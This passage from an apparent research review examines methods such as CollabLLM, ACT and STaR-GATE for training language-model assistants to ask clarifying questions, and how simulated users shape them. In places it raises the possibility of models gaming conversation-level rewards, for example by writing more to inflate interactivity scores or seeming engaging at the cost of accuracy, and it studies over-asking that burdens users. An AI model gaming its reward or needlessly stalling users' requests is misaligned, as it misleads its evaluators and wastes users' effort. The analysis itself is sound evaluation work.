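They used this data to fine-tune four versions of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. Two were trained only on the stored conversations, one with SFT and one with offline DPO. The other two were trained further on new conversations, with PPO starting from the SFT model and online DPO starting from the offline DPO model. In these online stages, Llama itself talks to the simulated user, so the scores reflect what happens when it has to continue from its own replies.

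In the stored conversations, GPT-4o plays the assistant. A question scores highly if GPT-4o then uses the answer well, which a much smaller model may not be able to do. The stored data also complicates the comparison with untrained Llama, because some of the improvement may come from imitating a stronger model, regardless of the reward used to select its replies.

In an appendix, Wu and colleagues argue that CollabLLM estimates what a reply causes, while earlier methods, including MTPO and REFUEL, only learn which replies are associated with good outcomes. That seems unfair to REFUEL, which also goes back to a turn, tries a second reply and compares the endings. Compared with REFUEL, CollabLLM adds two things: it averages several continuations and includes the user's time in the score. Any causal effect it measures is on GPT-4o-mini playing a user.

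### Results with simulated users

The tests use 100 Medium articles, 600 programming problems from the BigCodeBench benchmark, and 200 problems from the hardest level of the MATH dataset. GPT-4o-mini again simulates the user. The two baselines are the unmodified Llama-3.1-8B and the same model with a prompt that encourages follow-up and clarifying questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rates interactivity. All scores below are out of 100.

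| Model | Document BLEU | Code pass rate | Maths accuracy | Interactivity, documents | Interactivity, code | Interactivity, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.2 | 9.3 | 11.0 | 46.0 | 22.0 | 44.0 |
| Llama with prompt | 35.0 | 11.0 | 12.5 | 62.0 | 33.7 | 46.0 |
| SFT | 35.2 | 11.7 | 13.5 | 68.0 | 42.0 | 58.0 |
| PPO | 38.5 | 14.0 | 13.0 | 78.0 | 40.7 | 52.0 |
| Offline DPO | 36.4 | 12.3 | 15.5 | 82.0 | 46.7 | 50.0 |
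| Online DPO | 36.8 | 13.0 | 16.5 | 92.0 | 52.0 | 60.0 |

According to the abstract, CollabLLM improves task performance by 18.5% and interactivity by 46.3% on average. Both figures are relative gains of the online DPO model over a baseline, and the absolute gains in task performance are modest. Compared with the prompted Llama, maths accuracy rose from 12.5% to 16.5%, the code pass rate from 11.0% to 13.0%, and BLEU from 35.0 to 36.8.

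The largest relative gain, 32%, was in maths, but it amounts to only eight more correct answers out of 200. If the results were independent, two equally good models would differ by that much about a quarter of the time. The overall pattern is more convincing, since all four trained versions beat both baselines on all three task measures. Still, the best of them failed on more than four-fifths of the maths and code problems. PPO was better than online DPO on documents and code, so no single version was best throughout.

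The online DPO model also wrote less than the prompted Llama, by 8% in documents, 13% in code and 18% in maths, so its extra questions did not make the conversations longer to read. This is a good result, because a model could easily have learned to score well on interactivity by writing more.

The paper's interactivity figures have a small inconsistency. The 36.4% gain in maths compares the trained model's 60 with the unprompted Llama's 44, while the document and code gains use the stronger baseline. In maths, the stronger baseline is the prompted Llama, at 46. Using it reduces the maths gain to 30.4% and the average gain from 46.3% to about 44%.

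A more serious difficulty is that interactivity is both part of the training reward and one of the test measures. The essay *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Conversations* quotes the paper's description of a highly interactive assistant as one that is very engaging and asks all the relevant questions. Training a model on a judge's ratings of interactivity ought to raise the score a judge gives it, and the rise from 62 to 92 in documents shows that the optimisation worked. Only the study with people can provide evidence on whether users wanted the extra interaction.

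The judge's term may also account for most of the reward gain on documents. The formula weights its three terms equally. On a scale from 0 to 1, BLEU rose by 0.018 between the prompted Llama and the online DPO model, while the judge's interactivity score rose by 0.30. The saving in tokens was worth another 0.018. If the training scores were on the same scale as the test scores, nearly nine-tenths of the improvement in total reward came from the judge. The scales may have differed, since the average reward for preferred document replies was 0.312, which is lower than the three terms would add up to on the test scale.

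BLEU is also a flawed measure of good writing, because it measures similarity to one particular article, which the simulated user knows only through a summary. A user might be delighted with a speech that shares very few phrases with the reference speech. In code and maths, the task score is much closer to what a user would care about, so the smaller numbers there are more informative than those for documents.

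All three tasks also depend on having a reference solution. People usually ask for help because nobody has produced what they want, so a developer cannot compute S for most real requests. A judge model could estimate task success instead, but then two of the three terms would come from a judge, with only the token count as a check on it.

### How much looking ahead contributes

To separate the effect of looking ahead from the rest of the training, Wu and colleagues trained document models on several different rewards. One was a judge's rating of how helpful the single reply was, another was the task score alone, and a third combined all the terms of R* without simulating future turns. Models trained with one, two or three simulated future turns generally did better than these three baselines on BLEU, length and interactivity. Because only the reward differed, the comparison also addresses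 the worry about GPT-4o's influence, at least for documents. Performance generally improved with more simulated turns, and they chose two as a compromise between quality and computation.

A fuller version in the appendix shows the effect of each term by itself. Training on helpfulness ratings produced small improvements and much longer conversations, especially with larger windows. Training on the task score alone, with one future turn, gave a BLEU of 37.7, slightly above the online DPO model's 36.8, but the model was less interactive and often wordier. Training on the token penalty and the judge's rating, without the task score, gave an interactivity score of 74 but a lower BLEU. The combined reward is a compromise between aims that partly conflict, and a developer who cared only about the final document might do better without the judge. The same experiment on code would have been useful,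 because tests can show whether looking ahead leads to more working programs.

One coding example shows how the different rewards rank the same two replies. The user asks for a Python function that splits a text file into tokens using NLTK, a language-processing library. Without asking first, untrained Llama writes a function that also converts everything to lowercase, strips out the punctuation and deletes stopwords (very common words such as "the"). The simulated user later corrects these choices, but the final program still fails because stopwords are missing from its output.

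The trained model first asks which version of NLTK the user has, which NLTK tokenizer to use, and whether the function should handle errors such as a missing file. It also says it will leave the punctuation unchanged unless the user objects. The user answers in a few sentences, and the resulting program passes every test.

Wu and colleagues scored the two opening replies in several ways. The reply with the finished program got the higher helpfulness score. Both replies got a task score of zero, because the finished program was wrong and the other reply had not produced one yet. With all the terms combined but no simulated future turns, the reply with the questions scored slightly higher than the other. With two or three simulated turns, it scored far higher.

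This example illustrates the method well, but the question about the NLTK version wasn't worth asking, because the user didn't know the version and the finished program doesn't depend on it. MR gives one score to a whole reply, so that question was rewarded along with the useful ones. The token penalty hardly discourages such questions. In the code task, a ten-token question lowers the reward by 0.005, whether the user can answer it from memory or has to look something up.

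### Asking about ambiguous questions

Wu and colleagues also tested whether the behaviour carries over to a different task. They ran the online DPO model trained on code, without further training, on Abg-CoQA, a set of questions about short stories with the ambiguous ones labelled. In one story, a child goes to the zoo with her grandparents and then goes home. The question "Where did they go when they left?" could be about leaving the zoo or about the grandparents leaving the child. The assistant should ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous and answer when it is clear.

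The trained model asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16.3% for untrained Llama and 15.4% for GPT-4o. However, it answered only 72.3% of the clear questions directly, compared with 90.4% for Llama and 95.6% for GPT-4o. It therefore asked for unnecessary clarification nearly three times as often as it did before training.

The model learned something about which questions are ambiguous. Before training, Llama asked for clarification about 7 percentage points more often on ambiguous questions than on clear ones, and after training the difference was 25 points. But it also became more likely to ask in general.

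Wu and colleagues describe the trained model's accuracy on clear questions as high and point to its average accuracy across ambiguous and clear questions. That average is 62.6%, compared with 53.3% for Llama and 55.5% for GPT-4o, but it treats the two kinds of question as equally common. If asking an unnecessary clarifying question is as bad as failing to ask a needed one, the trained model makes fewer mistakes than Llama only when at least a third of users' questions are ambiguous. GPT-4o also scored slightly higher than the trained model on macro F1, another summary measure, at 56.6 against 55.1.

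The test records only whether the model asked or answered. It doesn't check the answers or whether the clarifying question addressed the actual ambiguity. A model could do well with a stock question such as "could you say more?"

### The study with 201 people

Wu and colleagues recruited 201 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Each participant wrote a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with help from untrained Llama, the prompted Llama or CollabLLM. Participants were assigned an assistant at random and weren't told which one they had.

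Participants chose a topic and made notes on at least six questions about it. They then exchanged at least eight messages with the assistant to write a document of 200 to 500 words. They rated the conversation from 1 to 10 after every three exchanges, and at the end rated the document and the whole interaction on the same scale. The average session took 28.4 minutes, including breaks, and paid $10.

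Documents written with CollabLLM received an average rating of 8.50. Of its users, 56.9% rated their document as very good, compared with 39.3% for untrained Llama, and 63.8% found the assistant highly engaging, compared with 42.6%. They spent 10.4% less time than users of untrained Llama and 15.6% less than users of prompted Llama. Ratings for untrained Llama fell between the sixth and ninth turns, while ratings for CollabLLM and prompted Llama rose as the conversation went on.

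The abstract's 17.6% increase in "user satisfaction" appears to be the percentage-point difference between 56.9% and 39.3%. If so, it measures the increase in the share of people who gave their document a top rating, which is narrower than satisfaction with the assistant. It also compares CollabLLM only with the untrained Llama. Writing for Microsoft, Wu and colleagues report gains over the best baseline of 0.12 points for document quality and 0.14 points for the interaction, both very small on a ten-point scale, and a saving of 129 seconds.

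The published percentages are consistent with groups of 58 people using CollabLLM and 61 using untrained Llama. If those were the group sizes, 33 people with CollabLLM and 24 with Llama rated their document as very good, a difference just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level. The difference in engagement, 37 people against 26, would be significant. An average gain of 0.12 points would be clearly more than chance in groups of this size only if the ratings within each group were almost identical.

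Some features of the design also favoured an assistant that asks questions. Participants had just written notes on their topic, so they had answers ready, and they had instructions to share the notes gradually and make a real effort to answer the assistant's questions. The rating guide listed useful follow-up questions among the signs of a good assistant. Everyone had to complete eight exchanges, so an assistant that produced a good draft after three could not save them any turns. The man with the speech has made no notes and isn't being paid to answer questions, so he might value them less.

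Even so, the study is the best evidence in the paper. The participants were real people who knew nothing about the method, and the finding on time is hard to attribute to bias in a judge model. Prompting Llama to ask questions made people slower, while training it on simulated conversations made them faster, so the trained model presumably asked better questions.

Participants' comments support this. According to Wu and colleagues, one participant complained that the prompted Llama kept asking the same questions, and another that the untrained Llama agreed with practically everything and offered no discussion. One CollabLLM user liked how it raised things they had never thought of. Another, quoted on the project's website, expected an immediate draft and was surprised to get questions first, but felt the result needed less editing to make it personal.

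CollabLLM also drew complaints. One person found the assistant too out of date to help with a recent sporting event and had to repeat information they had already given. Others called the writing bland or said it took extra work to make it personal, the opposite of what the pleased participant reported. Having to repeat an answer is arguably the worst of these faults for a model trained to ask questions, because the user makes the effort to answer and the assistant then doesn't use the answer. A training window of two future turns may be too short to catch this, since the repeated question could come four or five turns later.

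People rated their own documents, and no independent readers compared them. Writers who have answered many questions about a text may feel more attached to it, so some of the higher ratings could reflect that attachment more than the quality of the writing.

### Safety checks and later versions

An assistant that tries harder to find out what users want might also be more useful to users who want something harmful. Wu and colleagues checked this with 80 hostile requests, 20 each about violence, sexual content, self-harm and hatred. An automatic evaluator rated the replies from 0 (harmless) to 7. CollabLLM's category averages ranged from 0.94 to 1.00, and untrained Llama's from 0.88 to 1.01. Scores from 0 to 1 count as very low harm, and only Llama's 1.01 for hatred fell outside that range. The largest difference was for self-harm, where Llama averaged 0.89 and CollabLLM 1.00. Each model failed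 one of 320 evaluations.

This suggests that the training left Llama's existing refusals intact. But the check covered only replies to openly hostile requests, which have little to do with the risks peculiar to conversation-level rewards. It did not test whether the model had learned to get its simulated user to give up early, or to sacrifice accuracy to seem engaging. The 80 requests also do not cover users who begin with an innocent request and reveal their harmful purpose when the assistant asks for more detail.

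GPT-4o-mini played the user in both training and testing, which raises a further doubt. According to *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Conversations*, Wu and colleagues found that their human participants wrote shorter and more fragmentary messages than the simulated user, paid less attention to grammar, showed more emotion and changed direction unexpectedly. A model can therefore do well in the simulated tests partly by adapting to a polite and predictable user. Wu and colleagues call for simulators that learn from real users. They had also tried open models as the simulated user, but these often began solving the problem as if they were the assistant.

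Other developers can now train models this way fairly easily. The original code is public, and verl's *Recipe* (2025) adds the method to verl, an open-source library for reinforcement learning with language models. This version uses GRPO and, like the original, averages rewards over simulated futures. Its maths example gives accuracy and interactivity a weight of 1 each and subtracts 0.0001 per token, a fifth of the penalty in the paper, so these settings encourage brevity less. Developers can change the weights or replace the measures with their own. The recipe includes no scores, and Shirley Wu is one of its two implementers, so it makes replication easier but is not an independent replication.

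Developers who use this recipe must choose which language model plays the user. Wu and colleagues did not test how that choice affects the trained assistant, but *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) examines this question.

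## Deciding when to ask the user a question

When a request has two possible readings, one line of arithmetic shows whether a question is worth its cost to the user.

Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 0.7 probability that the man with the Saturday speech means a wedding. A speech for the right occasion is worth 1. A speech for the wrong one is worth 0.4 after he objects and the assistant fixes it. Answering at once is therefore worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.82 on average. If the assistant asks and he names the occasion, the result is worth 1 minus a penalty for the inconvenience of being asked, so asking is better only if that penalty is less than 0.18. At a probability of 0.95, answering at once is worth 0.97, and the penalty must be less than 0.03.

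In general, let p be the probability of the likelier reading, r the value of a repaired answer and c the cost of the question. Asking pays when

c < (1 − p)(1 − r)

Here 1 − p is the chance of a wrong guess, and 1 − r is the loss from a wrong guess. Uncertainty alone doesn't justify a question. The assistant may have no idea whether the man would rather open with "friends" or "colleagues", but he can change the word in a second, so r is close to 1 and the question is worth almost nothing.

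When a mistake is hard to undo, r can be negative. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published rules for how its models should behave, describes a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. If r is −5 for that mistake, asking a question is justified even when the assistant is 95% sure what the user meant, as long as asking reduces the value of the result by no more than 0.3.

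Users also give wrong or confused answers. *CAPTURE* (2026), which studies agents that remember a user's preferences, proves a version of the rule for this case. The agent should ask when its chance of being wrong exceeds the chance that the user's answer is wrong plus the ratio of the penalty for asking to the penalty for a full mistake. In the speech example, the penalty for a full mistake is 0.6, so if one answer in ten is wrong, the limit on the penalty for asking falls from 0.18 to 0.12. The proof assumes that users are equally likely to answer wrongly whichever reading is true, and it provides no evidence about how reliable real users are.

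An assistant has to estimate all these numbers from the conversation. The early training methods dealt mainly with how much an answer to the question would help. Researchers have only recently tried to measure the drawbacks of asking, and the formula still leaves out side effects. For example, *Is That Clear?* (2026) raises the possibility that being asked a question makes people feel understood and so rely more on the assistant's response.

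### Letting the rater see the next turn

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that assistants assume one reading of an ambiguous request because raters never see what a clarifying question would lead to. They therefore have the rater answer the question and read the assistant's next reply before comparing the outcome with an answer given without asking.

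They tried this on short factual questions that people had typed into Google. Several annotators had looked for the answers in Wikipedia, and they often came back with different ones, because a word such as "football" means different things to different people. Zhang and colleagues treat each answer as a simulated user who wanted it. The labelling then works as follows:

1. One fine-tuned model writes six candidate clarifying questions, and another writes a direct answer.
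2. Each simulated user replies to each clarifying question in line with the answer they want.
3. A further model reads each reply and answers the original question.
4. A clarifying question scores the share of users who end up with the answer they wanted. The direct answer scores the share of users it satisfies, and it wins any tie.
5. DPO trains the model on pairs of higher-scoring and lower-scoring replies.

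If three users each accept a different answer to the same query, a direct answer can satisfy only one of them and scores 1/3. A clarifying question that leads two of them to their answers scores 2/3 and beats the direct answer. If the question helps only one user, the scores tie and the direct answer wins.

The tie rule amounts to setting c just above zero, since any improvement is enough to justify a question. The labels also weight all readings equally, so with two readings p is always 0.5, even if nine people in ten mean the same thing. Both choices favour asking more often than the calculation would with realistic values of c and p.

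The test used 1,960 questions, 1,172 of which people had judged ambiguous. Answers were scored by F1, which here compares the set of answers a system gives with the set people expected. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters scored 24.8 when it always answered directly. When it always asked first, it scored 31.5 after plain fine-tuning and 36.5 after training on the simulated outcomes. Ranking the same candidate questions with a reward model built from single-turn ratings gave 30.9. The results for Llama 2 and Gemma were similar, and training on simulated outcomes scored about 4.5 points higher than using the single-turn reward model.

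This result supports the view that single-turn ratings are poor at identifying useful questions. The comparison doesn't test whether such ratings discourage questions altogether, because the reward model only compared questions with other questions.

The test may also overstate the gains. On the unambiguous questions, where there was nothing to clarify, asking first still raised Llama 3's score from 31.2 to 42.9. Zhang and colleagues conclude that clarifying questions help a model find correct answers in general. Another explanation is that the simulated user gave hints. GPT-4 played the user and had access to the intended answer. The researchers discarded replies that contained the answer, but the remaining replies could still have narrowed the search. People who type a question into Google usually don't know the answer, so they would be less able to give such hints.

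A version that could choose between asking and answering asked on 57% of the questions and scored 29.1. This was well below the score of the model that always asked, as expected when the scoring has no penalty for asking questions.

### Two other early methods

*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) focuses on which questions are useful. GPT-4 reads a description of an invented person, such as a bistro owner in Brooklyn, and writes an ideal reply to a request from that person, such as one for help with a job interview. A small Mistral model that can't see the description then asks questions for up to three turns, and another model answers in character. The two models hold ten conversations for each combination of person and request. The questioner is then fine-tuned to imitate the conversation that makes GPT-4's ideal reply most probable according to the original Mistral model.

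After two rounds of training, the model's replies beat the original model's in 72% of comparisons judged by GPT-4. The model improved partly by asking better questions and partly by learning to use what people told it. When the original model wrote the final replies from the trained model's conversations, the win rate peaked at 57% and then fell to 50%. The trained model learned to use people's answers because its training included a final reply to each conversation. When those replies were left out, it lost the ability to answer and kept asking questions.

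Zhang and colleagues tested a similar criterion on their factual questions, ranking each clarifying question by how probable it made the expected answers. This did 0.6 to 5.6 points worse, depending on the model, than checking whether the final answer was right. STaR-GATE also sets the length of each conversation at random and doesn't penalize questions, so the model never learns when not to ask one.

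*Learning to Clarify* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduces ACT, a method that directly trains a model to decide whether to ask or answer. It starts from conversations in which people have labeled which of the two is right. The recorded reply is the preferred example, and a large model writes a rejected reply that does the opposite. The model being trained also writes its own reply. If it asks when it should answer, or answers when it should ask, its reply becomes the rejected example. If it rightly asks, a simulated user responds and the conversation continues until the model answers. The whole exchange then becomes the preferred example if the final answer is good, or the rejected example if it is bad.

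One test uses questions about company accounts. In one example, a user asks for a firm's total liabilities, and the table has one figure for 2018 and another for 2019. An ordinarily fine-tuned model gives the 2019 figure, which is wrong for this user. The ACT model asks which year the user means, then answers correctly. With 50 training conversations, ACT scored 82.2 for choosing between asking and answering, compared with 69.0 for ordinary fine-tuning. With 250 conversations, the gap shrank to 89.6 against 86.9. These scores are macro F1, which weights asking and answering equally, however often each is the right choice.

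Leaving out the simulated continuations barely affected the choice of move (81.4 instead of 82.2), but the quality of answers given after a question fell from 57.2 to 50.1. As with STaR-GATE, much of the benefit came from using the user's answer well. The model learned which move to choose mostly from the human labels, and Chen and colleagues call their reliance on these labels the work's biggest limitation.

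### Charging for the user's effort

*Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) penalizes an agent's questions according to how hard they are to answer. The agents use tools and can ask the user questions as they work. One task is to find the functions in a codebase that need changing to fix a reported bug, and the other is to answer difficult research questions by searching documents. A language model first makes the requests vague, cutting the average bug report from 194 words to 11. GPT-5-Nano simulates the user, with access to the full request, and classifies each question by the effort needed to answer it.

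| Effort | What the question asks of the user | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The answer is in the full request | +0.05 if every question is of this kind |
| Medium | The user thinks about it but can't answer | −0.1 for each question |
| High | The user has to look something up, for example in the code | −0.5 for each question |

Success at the task earns up to 1 point, so a high-effort question has to raise the expected task score by half a point to be worth asking. Low-effort questions carry no penalty, however many the agent asks, although a real person still has to read and answer them. The training formula also keeps the total between 0 and 1, so an agent that fails completely loses no further points for asking bad questions.

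Another part of the reward covers how users prefer to be asked questions. Some of the 20 simulated preferences are plausible, such as multiple-choice questions only, questions only at the start, or no questions at all. Others, such as having every question in capital letters, test whether the agent can adapt.

Sun and colleagues trained Seed-OSS-36B, an open model, with GRPO. Its score for locating bugs from vague reports rose from 38.6 to 56.3, about level with GPT-5's 55.8. The share of sessions that required little effort from the user rose from 43.7% to 75.6%, compared with 36.6% for GPT-5. Gains on the research task were smaller, from 18.2 to 26.6 for correct answers and from 37.6% to 47.7% for low-effort sessions. The average gain of 16.7 points is relative to Seed-OSS before this training, although the abstract presents it as a lead over strong models including GPT-5.

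Training on task success alone produced nearly the same result on bugs, 56.8, but left the share of low-effort sessions at 42.5%. The effort reward therefore did little to improve the finished work, but it changed how much effort the user had to put in. A developer who looked only at task scores would miss this difference.

The trained agent also learned to tell vague requests from complete ones. It asked questions about all of the vague bug reports, up from half before training, and seldom asked when it had the full report. It averaged 1.2 questions per session.

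In preliminary runs with no bonus or penalties, the agent asked 4.65 questions per session, and only about half were good. Penalties alone cut this to 0.81 questions, 90% of them good, and adding the bonus raised it to 1.10, with 93% good. The number of good questions per session still fell from 2.39 with neither to 1.02 with both, so the agent gave up some questions that the user could easily have answered.

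Thirty-three people with programming experience then used three agents on 100 bugs each. They gave the trained agent an average overall rating of 3.75, against 3.45 for the untrained model and 3.79 for GPT-5. The trained agent asked at least one question in 98% of sessions, and participants thought the number of questions was about right in 79%. Some still complained that it asked too many questions, that the questions were too general or repeated, and that it looped without making progress when they couldn't supply a detail.

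It also asked these people more high-effort questions than the other agents did, although its training had penalised such questions. Sun and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated user's poor estimates of human effort. The participants even had an advantage over ordinary users, because they could see the full bug description and the correct fix while they answered.

### How to measure over-asking

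Models sometimes ask too many questions and sometimes too few. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reports, in its survey of earlier work, that ten models tested on ClarifyMT-Bench asked too few, and that this got worse as conversations went on. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) examined 300 sessions of simulated office work with three models, since replaced by newer ones. GPT-5.2 asked the user something in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The same paper notes that on a separate benchmark, GPT-5.2 asked too many questions, with the least benefit per question, and Gemini models asked too few.

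A useful test has to count both unneeded questions and failures to ask needed ones. On Abg-CoQA, the set of questions about short stories, one of the baselines for ACT chose correctly between asking and answering 88.0% of the time, but its macro F1 was only 46.8. A model that never asked would get almost exactly these scores if 88% of the questions were clear. A test that counted only needed questions would miss the opposite mistake. CollabLLM's training raised the number of needed questions on Abg-CoQA, but it also nearly tripled the unneeded ones. *AgentAbstain* checks for both mistakes by pairing each unclear task with a version in which the agent should act without asking.

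*LHAW* (2026), the benchmark on which GPT-5.2 asked too many questions, divides over-asking into specific faults. It marks a question as redundant if the agent has already asked it, and as unnecessary if the task description contains the answer. It also flags sessions in which the agent asked at least three questions and gained little from them. These checks are easier to apply than a general rating of annoyance. But they are used on tasks made unclear by deliberately removing information, and nobody has an exact record of what is missing from a real request.

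Counting questions treats "wedding or retirement?" the same as a paragraph-long question about a speaker's relationship with his audience. Zhang (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, adds a penalty for questions that a judge model rates as hard to read or not worth asking. When two conversations had the same number of questions, human annotators agreed with this measure about which one took more effort 75% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The measure is therefore informative but far from exact.

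Effort scores also depend on which model does the rating. Sun and colleagues tested their trained agent with five simulated users, and the share of low-effort sessions ranged from 75% with GPT-4o to 89% with GPT-5. They call the overall variation slight, but a 14-point difference is large enough to change how two agents rank.

### Prompts, uncertainty estimates and training

The simplest remedy is to tell the model when to ask, but this has worked poorly. Prompting Llama to ask questions made participants in CollabLLM's study slower. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues compared several ways of deciding whether their trained Llama 2 model should ask or answer. The worst was a prompt that made the model reason about ambiguity first, with an F1 of 15.6. Choosing at random gave 23.4, a separate model trained to predict when a question was needed gave 23.9, and the trained model's own choices gave 24.3.

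The policy was hardly better than chance at identifying the questions that people had labelled ambiguous, with 53.7% correct against 52.1%. The separate model got 59.0% correct. The policy had learned when its own direct answer was likely to be right, which is closer to what the formula requires, since the model can get a clear question wrong. But the margins are small, and these were weak models by today's standards.

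A firm limit on the number of questions works better than general advice. *Ask Less, Ask Better* limited eight models to between one and three questions in customer-service tasks. This reduced the burden on the user by 36 to 73%, while the models kept 86 to 94% of the task reward they earned with unlimited questions. Checking each question against the user's earlier answers reduced the burden by another 13% with little loss of reward. A limit needs no training, but it is the same whether the user has left out one fact or six.

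Uncertainty estimates are meant to help an agent decide whether a particular request needs a question. ClarifyGPT (2024) generates several programs from the same description and asks the user a question if they behave differently. According to *CONTRA* (2026), this leads to many unnecessary questions. *CONTRA*'s method tries to ask only questions whose answers would change what the program does, and uses each answer to choose the next question or stop. With agents built on GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, it had the best balance between asking necessary questions and avoiding unnecessary ones. It also did better than the coding tools Claude Code and OpenHands when they used the same model.

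That improvement fits the formula. Disagreement between programs shows that p is low, but a question is worth asking only if the difference matters to the user and the user can settle it. *AgentAbstain*'s survey mentions a related weakness, that models struggle to ask good questions even when they detect an ambiguity.

Training can teach a model to ask questions that are useful and that users can answer. *Asking What Matters* (2026) first studied which missing details affect success in software tasks and which questions users can answer, then rewarded a model for questions that did well on both counts. The resulting model, CLARITI, matched GPT-5's success rate of 36.8% with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. The study also found that success often levelled off or declined as the number of questions rose, so some of GPT-5's extra questions probably added work for the user without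 helping.

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) proposes a way to give credit to individual questions, which the simpler formulas in UserRL failed to do. A fixed model estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's response, and the reward for the question is the logarithm of the ratio. If the response raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the reward is ln 4, or about 1.39. If the probability doesn't change, the reward is zero. A separate reward covers whether the model should have asked at all. The method needs a known correct answer, so it can be used for finding a figure in a table but not for writing a retirement speech.

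None of these studies compares all the remedies on the same tasks, so any ranking is provisional. Training that penalizes questions has the best results so far, because it has reduced the burden on users without reducing task success. Training without a penalty can make over-asking worse, as happened in the preliminary runs by Sun and colleagues. For a developer who can't retrain the model, a limit of a few questions combined with a filter like *CONTRA*'s looks like a reasonable substitute.

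Timing matters as well when an agent works for a long time on its own. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* also supplied missing information at different points in the task. Information about the goal was most valuable about 10% of the way through, while details of the inputs stayed useful for longer. When the models decided for themselves when to ask, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through on average and Claude Sonnet 4.5 halfway through. By then, either may have done much of its work based on a wrong guess. Although Claude asked later, it completed 11% of its sessions successfully, compared with only 3% for GPT-5.2. Claude may have asked better questions, but the paper acknowledges that any other difference between the two models could also explain the gap.

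### Answering under a stated assumption

Writing "I've assumed a wedding" above a short draft raises r, so the repaired speech might be worth 0.8 instead of 0.4. Answering at once is then worth 0.94, and asking a question first is better only if the burden on the man is less than 0.06.

When the possible answers are short, the assistant can give them all. In ACT's example about company liabilities, the assistant could have replied that the figure was $1,305 for 2018 and $909 for 2019, in the table's units. That takes one line and saves the user a turn. ACT can't teach this, because it allows only two actions and the human labels mark asking as the correct one. Zhang and colleagues mention replies with several answers as a subject for future work. Similarly, the effort measure used by Sun and colleagues counts any wrong solution to a vague request as high effort if the agent asked nothing,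 even if it stated its assumption. Methods like these may therefore teach models to ask when a clearly labelled guess would serve the user better.

Stating an assumption instead of asking works less well when the task is long or the action is hard to reverse. The user may learn that the assumption was wrong only after an hour's work has been wasted or files have been deleted. The assistant also has to notice that it is assuming something. *AgentAbstain* cites a test, Noisy-ToolBench, in which agents tended to make up missing details when they used tools. An agent that doesn't notice it is doing this won't ask the user for the details or say that it assumed them.

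### Developers' written rules

Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists a guideline from the February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate." The October 2025 version discusses agents that might pursue the wrong goal. It tells the assistant to consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and to "ask clarifying questions as appropriate". This suggests asking when a wrong guess would do the most damage, but doesn't specify how much risk justifies a question. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record a further revision on 18 August 2026, which removed "outdated guidance for pre-reasoning models" and clarified how assistants should handle false premises, so the wording on questions may have changed.

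Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) states a general preference for "good values and judgment over strict rules". Applied to questions, this would have the model weigh each case, much as the formula does, without a fixed limit. A rule such as "always ask when a request is ambiguous" would be easier to check, but it would also make the assistant ask about "friends" and "colleagues".

Prompts for particular jobs can be more specific. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), a benchmark in which a coding agent plays a freelancer with an incomplete brief, the prompt tells the agent to inspect the existing files before asking anything and to base its questions on what it finds. The agent should prefer one topic per message and avoid opening with a generic questionnaire about the whole project. It should also propose options where useful, so that the client can often reply in a word or two.

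## How simulated users are built and how closely they match people

Researchers use simulated users mainly because training needs more conversations than people can easily supply. Wang, Geng and colleagues (*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, 2025) collected 2,124 conversations from 146 people, who spent two to three hours each on average. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, 2026) prepared 100,000 conversation openings to train one small assistant. At the first study's rate of about 15 conversations per person, collecting one human conversation per opening would take almost 7,000 people, and reinforcement learning usually needs several conversations per opening.

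A simulator can also replay a conversation from the same point with a different reply from the model, whereas a real user would remember the first attempt. REFUEL and CollabLLM rely on this ability.

Safety is another reason to use simulated users. *MUSE* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that simulation lets an agent learn without exposing real users to an untrained model. A partly trained model may give bad medical advice or pester someone with questions.

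Simulators write the user's messages and, in some systems, also score the assistant. CollabLLM uses GPT-4o-mini only for the messages, while a program and a judge model do the scoring. Errors in the two jobs affect training differently. If a simulator playing the man with the Saturday speech volunteers the occasion, the time limit and a true story in its first message, the policy never encounters a situation in which it should ask for them. If the simulator writes as he would but rates every draft highly, the policy does encounter that situation but learns that it doesn't need to ask.

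### From role-play to imitation

The simplest design is a role-played simulator, a general language model given a written goal and told to act as the user. τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, works this way. For example, the model playing the customer is given the goal of flying one way from New York to Seattle, and the agent has to find this out in conversation.

Role-play suits almost any task, and strong models follow long briefs well. But these models are trained to be helpful assistants, and they tend to write like assistants. *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared real conversations with ones in which GPT-5.6 Luna or DeepSeek-V4-Pro played the user. In their first message, real users stated 56% of what they wanted, while the two models stated 70 to 77%.

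Developers can make a simulated user's first message realistic by copying it from a real conversation. Naous and colleagues start each training conversation this way, and the simulator writes the user's messages from the second one on, guided by a summary of what the real user wanted. The copied message keeps its original vagueness, which matters a great deal for teaching the assistant when to ask questions. The simulator still has to invent the later messages, because the log contains no answer to copy if the new assistant asks something that the assistant in the original conversation didn't.

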